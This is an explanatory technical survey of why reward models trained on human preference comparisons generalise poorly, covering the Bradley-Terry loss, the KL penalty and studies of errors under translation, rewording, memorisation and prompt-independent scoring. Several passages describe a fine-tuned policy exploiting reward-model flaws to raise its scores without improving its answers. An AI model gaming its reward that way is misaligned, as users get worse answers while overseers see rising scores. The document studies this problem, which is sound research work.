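# Diagnosing Poor Generalisation in Reward Models Trained on Human Preferences

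## Reward models and what it means for one to generalise

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good people would find that response. Developers train it on comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fine-tune a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but most people can say which of two summaries they would rather read.

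The number a reward model returns is usually called the proxy reward, and the quality it should measure is called the true reward. Fine-tuning raises the proxy reward, but if the true reward doesn't rise with it, the language model earns higher scores while its answers to people get no better, or get worse. Developers usually check a reward model before fine-tuning by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, but a reward model can pass that check and still give misleading scores during fine-tuning.

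Reward models are used for only part of fine-tuning. In mathematics or programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is right, and *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses purpose-built verifiers for some tasks and a reward model for the others. Reward models are still used for open-ended responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant, includes a stage in which an open reward model scores everything the language model writes, with the aim of making its replies concise, helpful and harmless.

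### From comparisons to a fine-tuned policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out the steps in a form that is still used in later papers. They began with a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Hired labellers then compared pairs of summaries, and the released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. Each is a preference pair, consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

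The team built the reward model by adding a linear head to the fine-tuned language model. A language model turns its input into a long vector of numbers, its representation of the text, and the linear head is a list of weights that combines those numbers into one score. Training adjusts both the head and the language model until chosen summaries tend to score above rejected ones.

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes summaries and receives a score for each. A reinforcement learning algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The team could then collect new comparisons on the updated policy's output and repeat the process. Labellers preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for those from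 a supervised model ten times its size. This result partly explains why the method spread.

A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n candidate responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes the same method for a reward learned from demonstrations and notes that it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. With n = 16, the selected response scores, on average, at about the 94th percentile of the model's responses, so best-of-n stays among responses that the original model produces fairly readily. But after enough reinforcement learning updates, the policy may write responses that the original model would almost never have written, and the reward model has to score those too.

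For this reason developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally the supervised model that fine-tuning started from. The KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For a given prompt x it is the average, over responses y that the policy writes, of

log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

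where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two agree. Suppose a prompt admits only two responses and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that writes the first one 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.37. Had the reference model given that response a probability of 1%, the same policy would stand at 3.8, about ten times as far away. Moving towards responses that the reference model finds rare is what costs most.

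The policy then maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those the reward model met in training. How much protection this buys is visible in the exact solution, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives in a few lines:

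π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the score and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Scoring one point above a rival multiplies a response's odds against that rival by e^(1/β). At β = 0.05, a default in some public code, that factor is e^20, or about 485 million. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that the penalty discourages large changes to the policy without preventing them. It also shows that a one-point error in the score moves the policy exactly as far as a one-point difference in quality.

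### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference d between the two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The loss for one preference pair is −log σ(d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's and the logarithm is natural. If the chosen response scores 1.0 higher, the model assigns a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.731 to the choice people made, and the loss is 0.313. If it scores 1.0 lower, the probability is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. A tie gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. The loss is lopsided for large differences, at 0.007 when the chosen response scores five points higher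 and 5.007 when it scores five points lower.

The model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so the comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Scores of 2 and 1 for two answers give the same prediction as 102 and 101, and Zhao proves this in general. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. The constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because it shifts all n candidates equally, or the optimal policy, because it is absorbed into Z(x). Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, which fixes one overall constant but leaves the constant for each prompt undetermined.

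Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what a reward model learns when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry form. They rewrite the average loss as a constant plus a weighted sum of KL divergences between the real preference probabilities and the model's. The sum has one term for each pair of responses, weighted by how often that pair appears in the data. If the real probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry form and the network can express them, minimising the loss recovers them. Otherwise, it gives the closest fit as measured by the weighted sum.

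The form is a real restriction. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model must predict that they prefer A to C 84.5% of the time, whatever they in fact do. The weighting matters more for what follows, because a pair that nobody ever compared has a weight of zero. The result of Pukdee and colleagues guarantees correct probabilities for the kinds of comparison that the data contain and is silent about the rest. (How quickly a finite dataset gets there depends on the margins between responses and on how well the comparisons connect them, which belongs with the discussion of uncertainty.)

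### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count a tie as half correct and measure held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on pairs not used in training. Accuracy depends on the prompts and pairs used to measure it, and in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it relative to a given distribution of response pairs.

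No one should expect a reward model to reach 100% accuracy, because the people judging the comparisons disagree. In the Reddit project, the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. An accuracy between 70% and 80% may be close to the highest that such data allow.

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match people's choices: among all the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.73, people choose the favoured response about 73% of the time. Accuracy cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the responses are ranked. Multiplying every score by ten keeps the ranking the same but changes a probability of 0.731 to 0.99995. This does not affect best-of-n selection, but it does affect reinforcement learning with a fixed β. The score enters the optimal policy as r/β, so making scores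 ten times as large has the same effect as making the KL penalty one-tenth as strong.

### Four meanings of "generalises well"

Someone who calls a reward model good at generalising may have any of four properties in mind. They come apart in practice.

The most modest form of generalisation is correctly ranking new pairs from the same source as the training data. Developers measure it by setting aside part of the dataset for testing. Stiennon and colleagues did this for seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1% and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. Both trends are reassuring, but they were measured on summaries from the same mix of models and posts that the reward models had trained on.

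A stronger property is correct ranking under distribution shift, when prompts or responses differ from those in training. On news summaries, which they had never trained on, the Reddit reward models matched labellers' preferences 62.4% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% at 6.7 billion. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model almost matched their level of agreement. But a reward model that generalises under one kind of shift may not generalise under another. Razin, Lin and colleagues compared linear-head reward models with "implicit" ones, which derive the score from the probability that a language model gives to the response. The linear-head models usually did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, while the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

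During RLHF, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, as Razin and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Fine-tuning therefore needs the reward model to rank these on-policy responses correctly, and accuracy on a benchmark of other prompts and other models' responses can mislead. This mismatch is also a distribution shift, and the reward model helps cause it because the policy moves towards responses with high scores, including some that are high by mistake.

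*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a small example of a reward model that ranks new pairs well when they come from the same source as its training data, but fails on-policy. In this toy task, a "response" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over the square, and the starting policy scatters points around the centre. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, trained on comparisons between points from the starting policy. It ranked pairs from that policy accurately. As the policy moved, the model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

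The network's four units cannot reproduce the whole surface, so training finds the best fit where the data lie, and that fit is poor elsewhere. More comparisons from the starting policy would not help. The paper proves that even with unlimited such data, the best fit to the starting policy's responses is generally not the best fit to a later policy's. When the researchers retrained the network with extra weight on the old comparisons that the new policy would be more likely to produce, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

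Their experiments with language models are less clear on this point. A larger "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward, and the paper reports win rates and gold scores rather than on-policy accuracy. On Reddit summaries, the retraining method raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter policy from 62.9% to 73.6%. However, the method also updates the reference model for the KL penalty at each round. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain required no change to the reward model. The reweighting was also very weak. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which gives less than 5% extra weight to a pair that the new policy is 10^20 times as likely to produce as the old one. The toy task shows the mechanism, but it is unclear how much of the problem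 in language models that mechanism explains.

On-policy failure is not inevitable either. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model to judge responses to problems with an answer key, so it could check the reward against the key for all 25,600 responses in each run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's rate of correct answers. This is good on-policy behaviour, but the run was short and the reward did not come from a Bradley-Terry model of human preferences.

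The last property is low regret in the finished policy. Regret is the true reward lost by using the policy that fine-tuning produced instead of the best one available. Developers care most about regret, and ranking accuracy does not determine it. Ackermann and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a reward model with small training error can still lead to large regret. A reward model may rank perfectly but separate responses by such small margins that the policy hardly changes. There may also be nothing to rank. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so the judge's better ranking affected only a minority of updates. Conversely, errors among terrible responses do not increase regret if the policy never writes those responses.

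### What a diagnostic needs

A diagnostic is a measurement taken on a reward model to predict how well the model will generalise. It is useful only if it can be done before poor generalisation causes harm and takes less effort than discovering the problem by using the model, so it makes sense to sort diagnostics by what they require.

Some measurements need only the training gradients. For each preference pair, training computes a gradient, which determines how the pair changes the reward model's parameters, and measuring its size takes little extra computation. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits that size into two factors, how wrong the current ranking is and how far apart the two responses' representations are. These measurements need no new responses or labels, but they contain no direct information about responses outside the training set, so experiments have to establish any link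 to on-policy behaviour.

Other diagnostics, such as reward variance, need responses but no labels. Reward variance is the spread of scores that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that low reward variance makes fine-tuning slow, however accurate the reward model is. Anyone with the policy and the reward model can compute it before fine-tuning starts. Without labels, however, none of these diagnostics can show whether the scores are right. *Rufus-Air* plots the reward-model score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. The curve shows whether gains in score carry over to new prompts, but it would rise in the same way if the policy had found a flaw in the reward model that raises scores on any prompt.

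Measuring accuracy and calibration requires labels. Existing datasets already include them, and a public benchmark spreads their cost over many users. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy scores are a strong signal for best-of-n selection but only a prerequisite for success in RLHF. On-policy accuracy is more expensive to measure because people must compare newly generated responses each time the policy changes. In experiments, researchers often avoid this expense by using an answer key or a gold reward model, but a developer who can rely only on human judgement has to pay for the new labels.

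Fine-tuning a policy and measuring the result takes the most compute of any option, about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in the Reddit project. The policy has already been trained by then, so the result comes too late to be much of a warning. Full runs are more useful for checking the diagnostics that need less compute. For example, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained policies against a range of reward models and compared the gain in true reward with several versions of accuracy. Accuracy on the prompts used for fine-tuning predicted which reward model was better much more reliably than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

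## Errors on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A reward model can misrank responses before anyone optimises a policy against it. Researchers find such errors by training a reward model on one set of comparisons and then, without further training, measuring its accuracy on prompts or responses of another kind. These errors matter once the policy produces responses unlike those in the training pairs, and they also help show what the score depends on. For example, a model that rewards length is as accurate as one that rewards quality wherever the better answer is also the longer one, so distinguishing them requires pairs in which the better answer is not longer.

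### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment comparing unfamiliar prompts with unfamiliar responses. The team took a public reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and tested it on the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had released. Both the comparisons and the reward model's training data were in English. The team then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

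| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and left the model overconfident, while translating the prompt lowered accuracy by only 2 points and slightly improved calibration. Calibration error here is the average gap between the probability the model gave its favoured response and its accuracy, calculated across ten bins of pairs grouped by that probability.

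For finer control over the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability that they raised step by step. Accuracy fell as the responses became more garbled. Confidence fell too, but later. With light damage to the responses, the model was therefore wrong more often and nearly as sure of itself. With heavy damage, confidence caught up, and calibration ended up better than on clean text. That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and useless. The overconfidence on lightly damaged text is more worrying, since a policy early in fine-tuning also writes text only slightly different from the training responses. (Random word changes are a poor imitation of what a policy does, though, and LeVine and colleagues do not claim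 that they represent any real shift. The study also proposes a way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which belongs with uncertainty and distance.)

Even when the team replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because a summary's fluency doesn't depend on the post it summarises. But the result suggests that much of the score came from the response alone.

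### When obedience and its usual signs come apart

Translation leaves the task itself unchanged. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts of many other kinds. Each has one dataset for training the reward model and another for testing it. They fine-tuned their main model, LLaMA-30B, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

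Most of the shifts were simply large differences between training and test data. A reward model trained only to judge answers to Python programming tasks ranked answers to questions about US history with 84% accuracy. Training on easy visual puzzles carried over to much harder ones. These results might suggest that the model had learned to judge in general whether a response follows its instruction.

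Two of the eight categories test that conclusion with pairs in which obedience conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. One simplified example asks for an animal that barks, forbids an answer in capitals, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often scored the disobedient answer higher. It also scored accurate answers above inaccurate ones when the prompt explicitly asked for an inaccurate one, and it favoured answers that repeat common human misconceptions.

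Clymer and colleagues noticed that these mistakes resembled those of a much cruder rule, which picks the response with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The rule needs no preference data. The trained reward model agreed with it on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%.

One possible explanation is that good answers in the training data tend to be predictable, so the model learned to use predictability as a cue. If so, the overlap in mistakes should be largest for models trained on the datasets where predictability best identifies the good answer. Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.2. They suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up whatever features are already prominent from pretraining, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak. Better preference pairs would fix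 the problem if the pairs taught the cue, but might do little if it came from pretraining.

Larger models did better on the shifts that were simply large, but on average they did no better on those designed to expose a wrong rule. These were LLaMA models from 2023 with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current models. Within that range, small models were a good guide to where large ones would fail. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation between the accuracies of the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models was 0.90.

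The GENIES benchmark keeps 15 of the shifts, chosen because ordinary fine-tuning performed badly on them. Clymer and colleagues tried seven training methods on these shifts. The best, mass mean shift, compares a response's internal representation with a direction found from the training examples. Even this method was close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. Because the shifts were chosen to be hard, this result is weak evidence of how often reward models fail in general, but comparisons between methods are more informative. On data like their training data, LoRA averaged 94% accuracy and mass mean shift 86%. Under the 15 shifts, however, mass mean shift improved on the perplexity rule by about three times as much as LoRA did.

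### Small changes of wording

The GENIES pairs are contrived, so ordinary text might cause less trouble. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench*, using ten of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs and the forerunner of RewardBench 2. They rewrote the benchmark's pairs in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some changes were mechanical, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of a text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitated natural noise with paraphrases, typing errors, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group targeted particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

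Wu and colleagues looked mainly at rankings because a change may justify a lower score. An answer wrapped in stray quotation marks is slightly worse, for example. But if both answers in a pair have the same quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

Accuracy fell for every type of model, large and small. Some of the more adversarial changes pushed it below chance, and natural ones such as paraphrasing also caused large drops. The clearest case is the maths problems in RewardBench, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading that reads "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The mathematics had not changed, so some of the original accuracy must have come from the formatting.

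The changes also affected how the models ranked. Seven of the ten models output a score directly, and the most accurate of these seven on the original pairs lost first place among them under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may therefore pick a different one than they would after testing on lightly edited text.

The same paper tries a remedy. The team paraphrased each training response and added a penalty for scoring the paraphrase differently from the original. With r(x, y) for the score, s for the human rating and ỹ for the paraphrase, the training loss for each response becomes

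(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where α sets the weight of the penalty. (The first term is a squared error because this dataset has ratings rather than comparisons.) The table gives accuracy on the original and the rewritten benchmark for a model trained with the penalty and one trained without it.

| Part of the benchmark | Standard, original | Standard, rewritten | With penalty, original | With penalty, rewritten |
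|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

With the penalty, the drop in accuracy from original to rewritten text on chat shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from better accuracy on the rewritten text and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the original. On safety the drop also shrank, but accuracy was lower on both versions. Surprisingly, the penalty barely reduced the drop from paraphrasing itself on harder chat (6.6 points to 6.4) and slightly increased it on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). The drop from the other changes shrank in all four parts, so the penalty's effect was broader than tolerance for paraphrase.

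In best-of-64 selection and related tests, outputs chosen with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those chosen with the standard one. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so human judgements would be stronger evidence.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

How much a reward model suffers from a change of wording depends partly on how it computes the score. The linear-head design is often called an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, which can be solved for the score:

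r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. A language model trained with DPO therefore also works as a reward model, scoring a response by how much more probable training has made it.

Explicit and implicit reward models can in principle represent the same preferences. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on the other two and on three more. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit models were modestly less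 accurate there, by 3% on average and 7% at most.

They then tested whether a gap of that size matters. A 2-billion-parameter language model wrote new responses, a reward model picked the better ones, and they used DPO to train the language model on those choices. The language model started with a win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% when trained with explicit scores and 11.1% when trained with implicit scores. The gain was more than three times as large with explicit scores, though they tested only one small language model.

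An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a popular explanation for the gap, that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues trained an implicit and an explicit model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit model reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route.

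Their own explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose the model trains on a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. How does the score of some other response change? For an explicit model, if training adjusts only the linear head and leaves the representations alone, the change is

η · g · ⟨ h_new , h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here h is a representation, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong ranking. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. A new response's reward therefore rises if its representation points in broadly the same direction as the vector from the rejected response's representation to the chosen one's. The response's wording affects this change only through its representation. Two answers with the same meaning usually have similar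 representations, so training on one also changes the reward for the other.

For an implicit model, the corresponding formula compares the new response with the training responses token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the two tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, so the effect of training carries over to the new response. It can be negative when they differ, most likely when both would fit the same place in a sentence. A language model's probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so raising the probability of "yes" can lower that of "certainly". Training can therefore reduce the score of a good answer because the answer makes the same point as a training response in different words.

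Razin and colleagues tested this with statements that a person might agree or disagree with. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which they labelled as chosen, and four expressing disagreement. Both designs learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so what the implicit models had learned reversed the ranking when the wording changed.

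The experiment is deliberately extreme, with only eight training responses, and the formula assumes fixed representations, although all the models' parameters were trained in the experiments. On realistic data the differences are smaller, and implicit models matched or beat explicit ones when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Lin and colleagues trained on chat, instruction-following and summarisation and left code and reasoning for later work, so the two papers do not conflict there. On familiar data, however, Lin and colleagues found a tie, while Razin and colleagues found explicit models consistently ahead on general chat. Razin and colleagues attribute their result to test responses that resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

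The formula for explicit models also shows how they can learn the wrong feature, because a training step raises rewards along the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, whatever that direction encodes. Suppose that representations had two coordinates, the first tracking length and the second correctness, and that a response at (2, 1) was preferred to one at (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0). Its inner product with a long, wrong answer at (3, 0) is 3, so that answer's reward would rise by three units. Its inner product with a short, correct answer at (0, 5) is 0, so that answer's reward would not change. Explicit models avoid relying on exact wording, but they can learn any other superficial cue that their representations make easy to read.

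### What reward models memorise

To see which cues a reward model picks up from real preference data, it helps to know how it treats the same pair with and without having trained on it. This is the idea behind counterfactual memorisation, which Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied to reward models. For each preference pair they define

memorisation = (average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in the training data) − (average probability when it is held out)

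The memorisation score for a pair is the average probability that the model gives to the response the person chose when the pair is in the training data, minus the average when it is left out. The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6, and the model ranks the pair correctly only because it was trained on it. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, training on the pair made little difference. A low score can also mean that the model ranks the pair wrongly whether or not it was trained on it, so Verhoeven and colleagues also report both averages.

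Measuring both averages requires many training runs. The team trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, arranged so that every pair was in 20 of them and held out of 5. They assigned whole users to subsets, because a model that had trained on one person's other choices might recognise that person's taste. (Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from gradients, without retraining, and belong with the agreement between training gradients.)

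The paper uses two datasets of conversations in which the person who wrote the prompt also judged the replies. PRISM has about 1,400 users and 57,900 preference pairs. In the opening turn of each conversation, the replies came from a pool of 21 language models, and users rated each reply from 1 to 100. The other dataset, which the paper calls COMMUNITY, has about 770 users and 137,000 pairs in its English-language portion. A single language model wrote all four replies in every turn, and users only marked their favourite.

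The team then described each response by 84 features, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added the datasets' information about users and models, and trained a small network to predict the two averages and the memorisation score from the differences between chosen and rejected responses. Revel and colleagues had already used regression on features labelled by a language model to study what a reward model has learned, but the link to memorisation was new. The features explained 39% of the variance in memorisation on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

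#### Easy pairs take up the memory

The gap between the person's ratings of the two responses strongly predicted how well the model ranked pairs it had trained on, but was a much weaker predictor for held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. The model widened the score differences on pairs with a clear winner, which is an easy way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss but does little to improve its ranking of new pairs. Ideally, a reward model would handle obvious cases with a general rule and memorise the difficult ones.

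This finding calls for some caution in the case of PRISM, because the training loss included a term based on users' ratings, so the size of the rating gap could affect the fit directly. The loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, and the same pattern appeared when the team estimated the gap from prompts that several users had seen. The extra term is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

#### Traces of how the data were collected

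On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each response. The reward model's input does not name the language model, but language models have recognisable styles. On held-out pairs, the reward model tended to favour responses from the models that users generally liked. It did badly when a less popular model had written the better answer, and could rank those pairs correctly only after training on them.

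Favouring the style of popular models is partly sensible, since those models presumably write better answers on average. It becomes a problem in fine-tuning, where every response comes from the policy, so the style of the source gives no information about which response is better. Consistent with this, the reward models ranked PRISM pairs less accurately when both responses came from the same model.

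A different pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, which has only one source of responses. Held-out accuracy was much lower for users with no education beyond secondary school. The team found no difference in these users' command of English or in their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, designed to bring in people with less education. The paper concludes that the models had memorised this group's characteristics through its prompts and choices, but does not identify those characteristics.

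#### Simple rules applied too widely

On held-out pairs, the reward models relied heavily on length, complexity and compliance. They did well when the chosen response was longer and more complex than the rejected one, and badly when it was shorter. They also generalised easily to cases where people preferred a response that complied with the request, but had to memorise those where people preferred a refusal.

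The team reached a similar result in a second analysis, without a predefined list of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks representations down into a small number of recurring features, to look for what distinguished the most heavily memorised pairs. In PRISM, these pairs had a very brief chosen response, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling scores both in and out of training often concerned divisive political topics, where users could be expected to choose differently. No single ranking could satisfy all of them, so these scores are not plainly errors. The team found much less of a pattern in COMMUNITY.

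Length is the familiar example of such a shortcut. Because a model can memorise its training data, it can rank short, good answers correctly throughout that data and still judge new answers by length. Its training accuracy would look excellent, and its correct rankings of short answers would seem to show that it had learned when brevity is better.

#### How far the findings reach

The models in this study had about one billion parameters, and LoRA trained only about 2% of that number. Reward models in use today are often larger. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the study on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two models' memorisation scores were strongly correlated, and the same groups of features mattered most in both. The larger model memorised slightly more and did only slightly better on held-out pairs. The researchers draw no conclusions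 about models above ten billion parameters.

The estimates are also noisy, because each pair has only five held-out runs, and the regression shows associations rather than causes. Held-out accuracy was best after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY. The team continued for three passes to give memorisation time to develop, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. The study therefore describes models trained for longer than a careful developer would choose. The fall also matters in practice, because it shows that reward models can start to lose accuracy on new pairs after seeing each training pair once, even as the training loss keeps dropping.

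Because the shortcuts come from the dataset, they will also improve accuracy on a test set drawn from it. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole source models instead of random pairs.

### Whether the score depends on the prompt

Length, formatting and the style of a source model are all properties of the response. A reward model could use every one of them without reading the prompt. LeVine and colleagues' results with random prompts pointed to this possibility in 2023, and Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, propose a way to measure it. They divide the difference in score between two responses into two parts:

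score difference = prompt-free part + prompt-related part

The prompt-free part is the preference the model would show between the two responses if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related part is what the actual prompt adds. For example, if a model scores one response 2.0 points above another, and would score it 1.8 points above if the prompt were unknown, the prompt-related part is only 0.2 points.

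The Bradley-Terry loss falls just as much when training enlarges the prompt-free part as when it enlarges the prompt-dependent part, so it does not discourage the model from learning that longer or better-formatted responses win. Ordinary held-out accuracy can miss this problem because both responses in a test pair answer the same prompt, and if winners tend to share a style, a model that recognises the style will do well. The weakness appears when a different prompt should reverse the ranking. For example, a one-line definition should beat a tutorial if the prompt asks for a short definition, but not if it asks for a tutorial.

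Mao and colleagues use the division in training, giving priority to pairs with a small prompt-free part, from which the model has to learn how well a response matches its prompt. They tested the method on data where 80% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, and on data with deliberately misleading prompts.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that systematically reverses the ranking of responses by changing the prompt. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions in clearly different styles, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and organised they were. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt for which that answer was the most suitable of the four. For example, in a set of answers explaining armed robbery, a terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one goes with a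 request for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt bring the total to 13,164 prompts.

In this design, a model whose scores do not depend on the prompt ranks the four answers in the same order every time. For any two answers, it is right under the prompt written for one and wrong under the prompt written for the other, so its accuracy on pairs is exactly 50%. Its top-ranked answer is correct for one prompt in four, so its accuracy at picking the best of the four is 25%. A model can exceed these baselines only if its scores depend on the prompt.

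Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The prompts stated what kind of answer the user wanted, so the models did not have to guess. The best model reached 69.97% accuracy on pairs and chose the right answer out of four about 49% of the time. So the prompt influences the scores of good reward models, but about half the time not enough to put the requested style first.

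Two of the tested models allow another comparison of explicit and implicit designs, since both belong to the Tulu 3 family and were built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The explicit model scored 62.7% on pairs and 39.3% on the choice among four. The implicit model, trained with DPO, scored 55.4% and 31.1%, not far above the baseline for a model that does not use the prompt.

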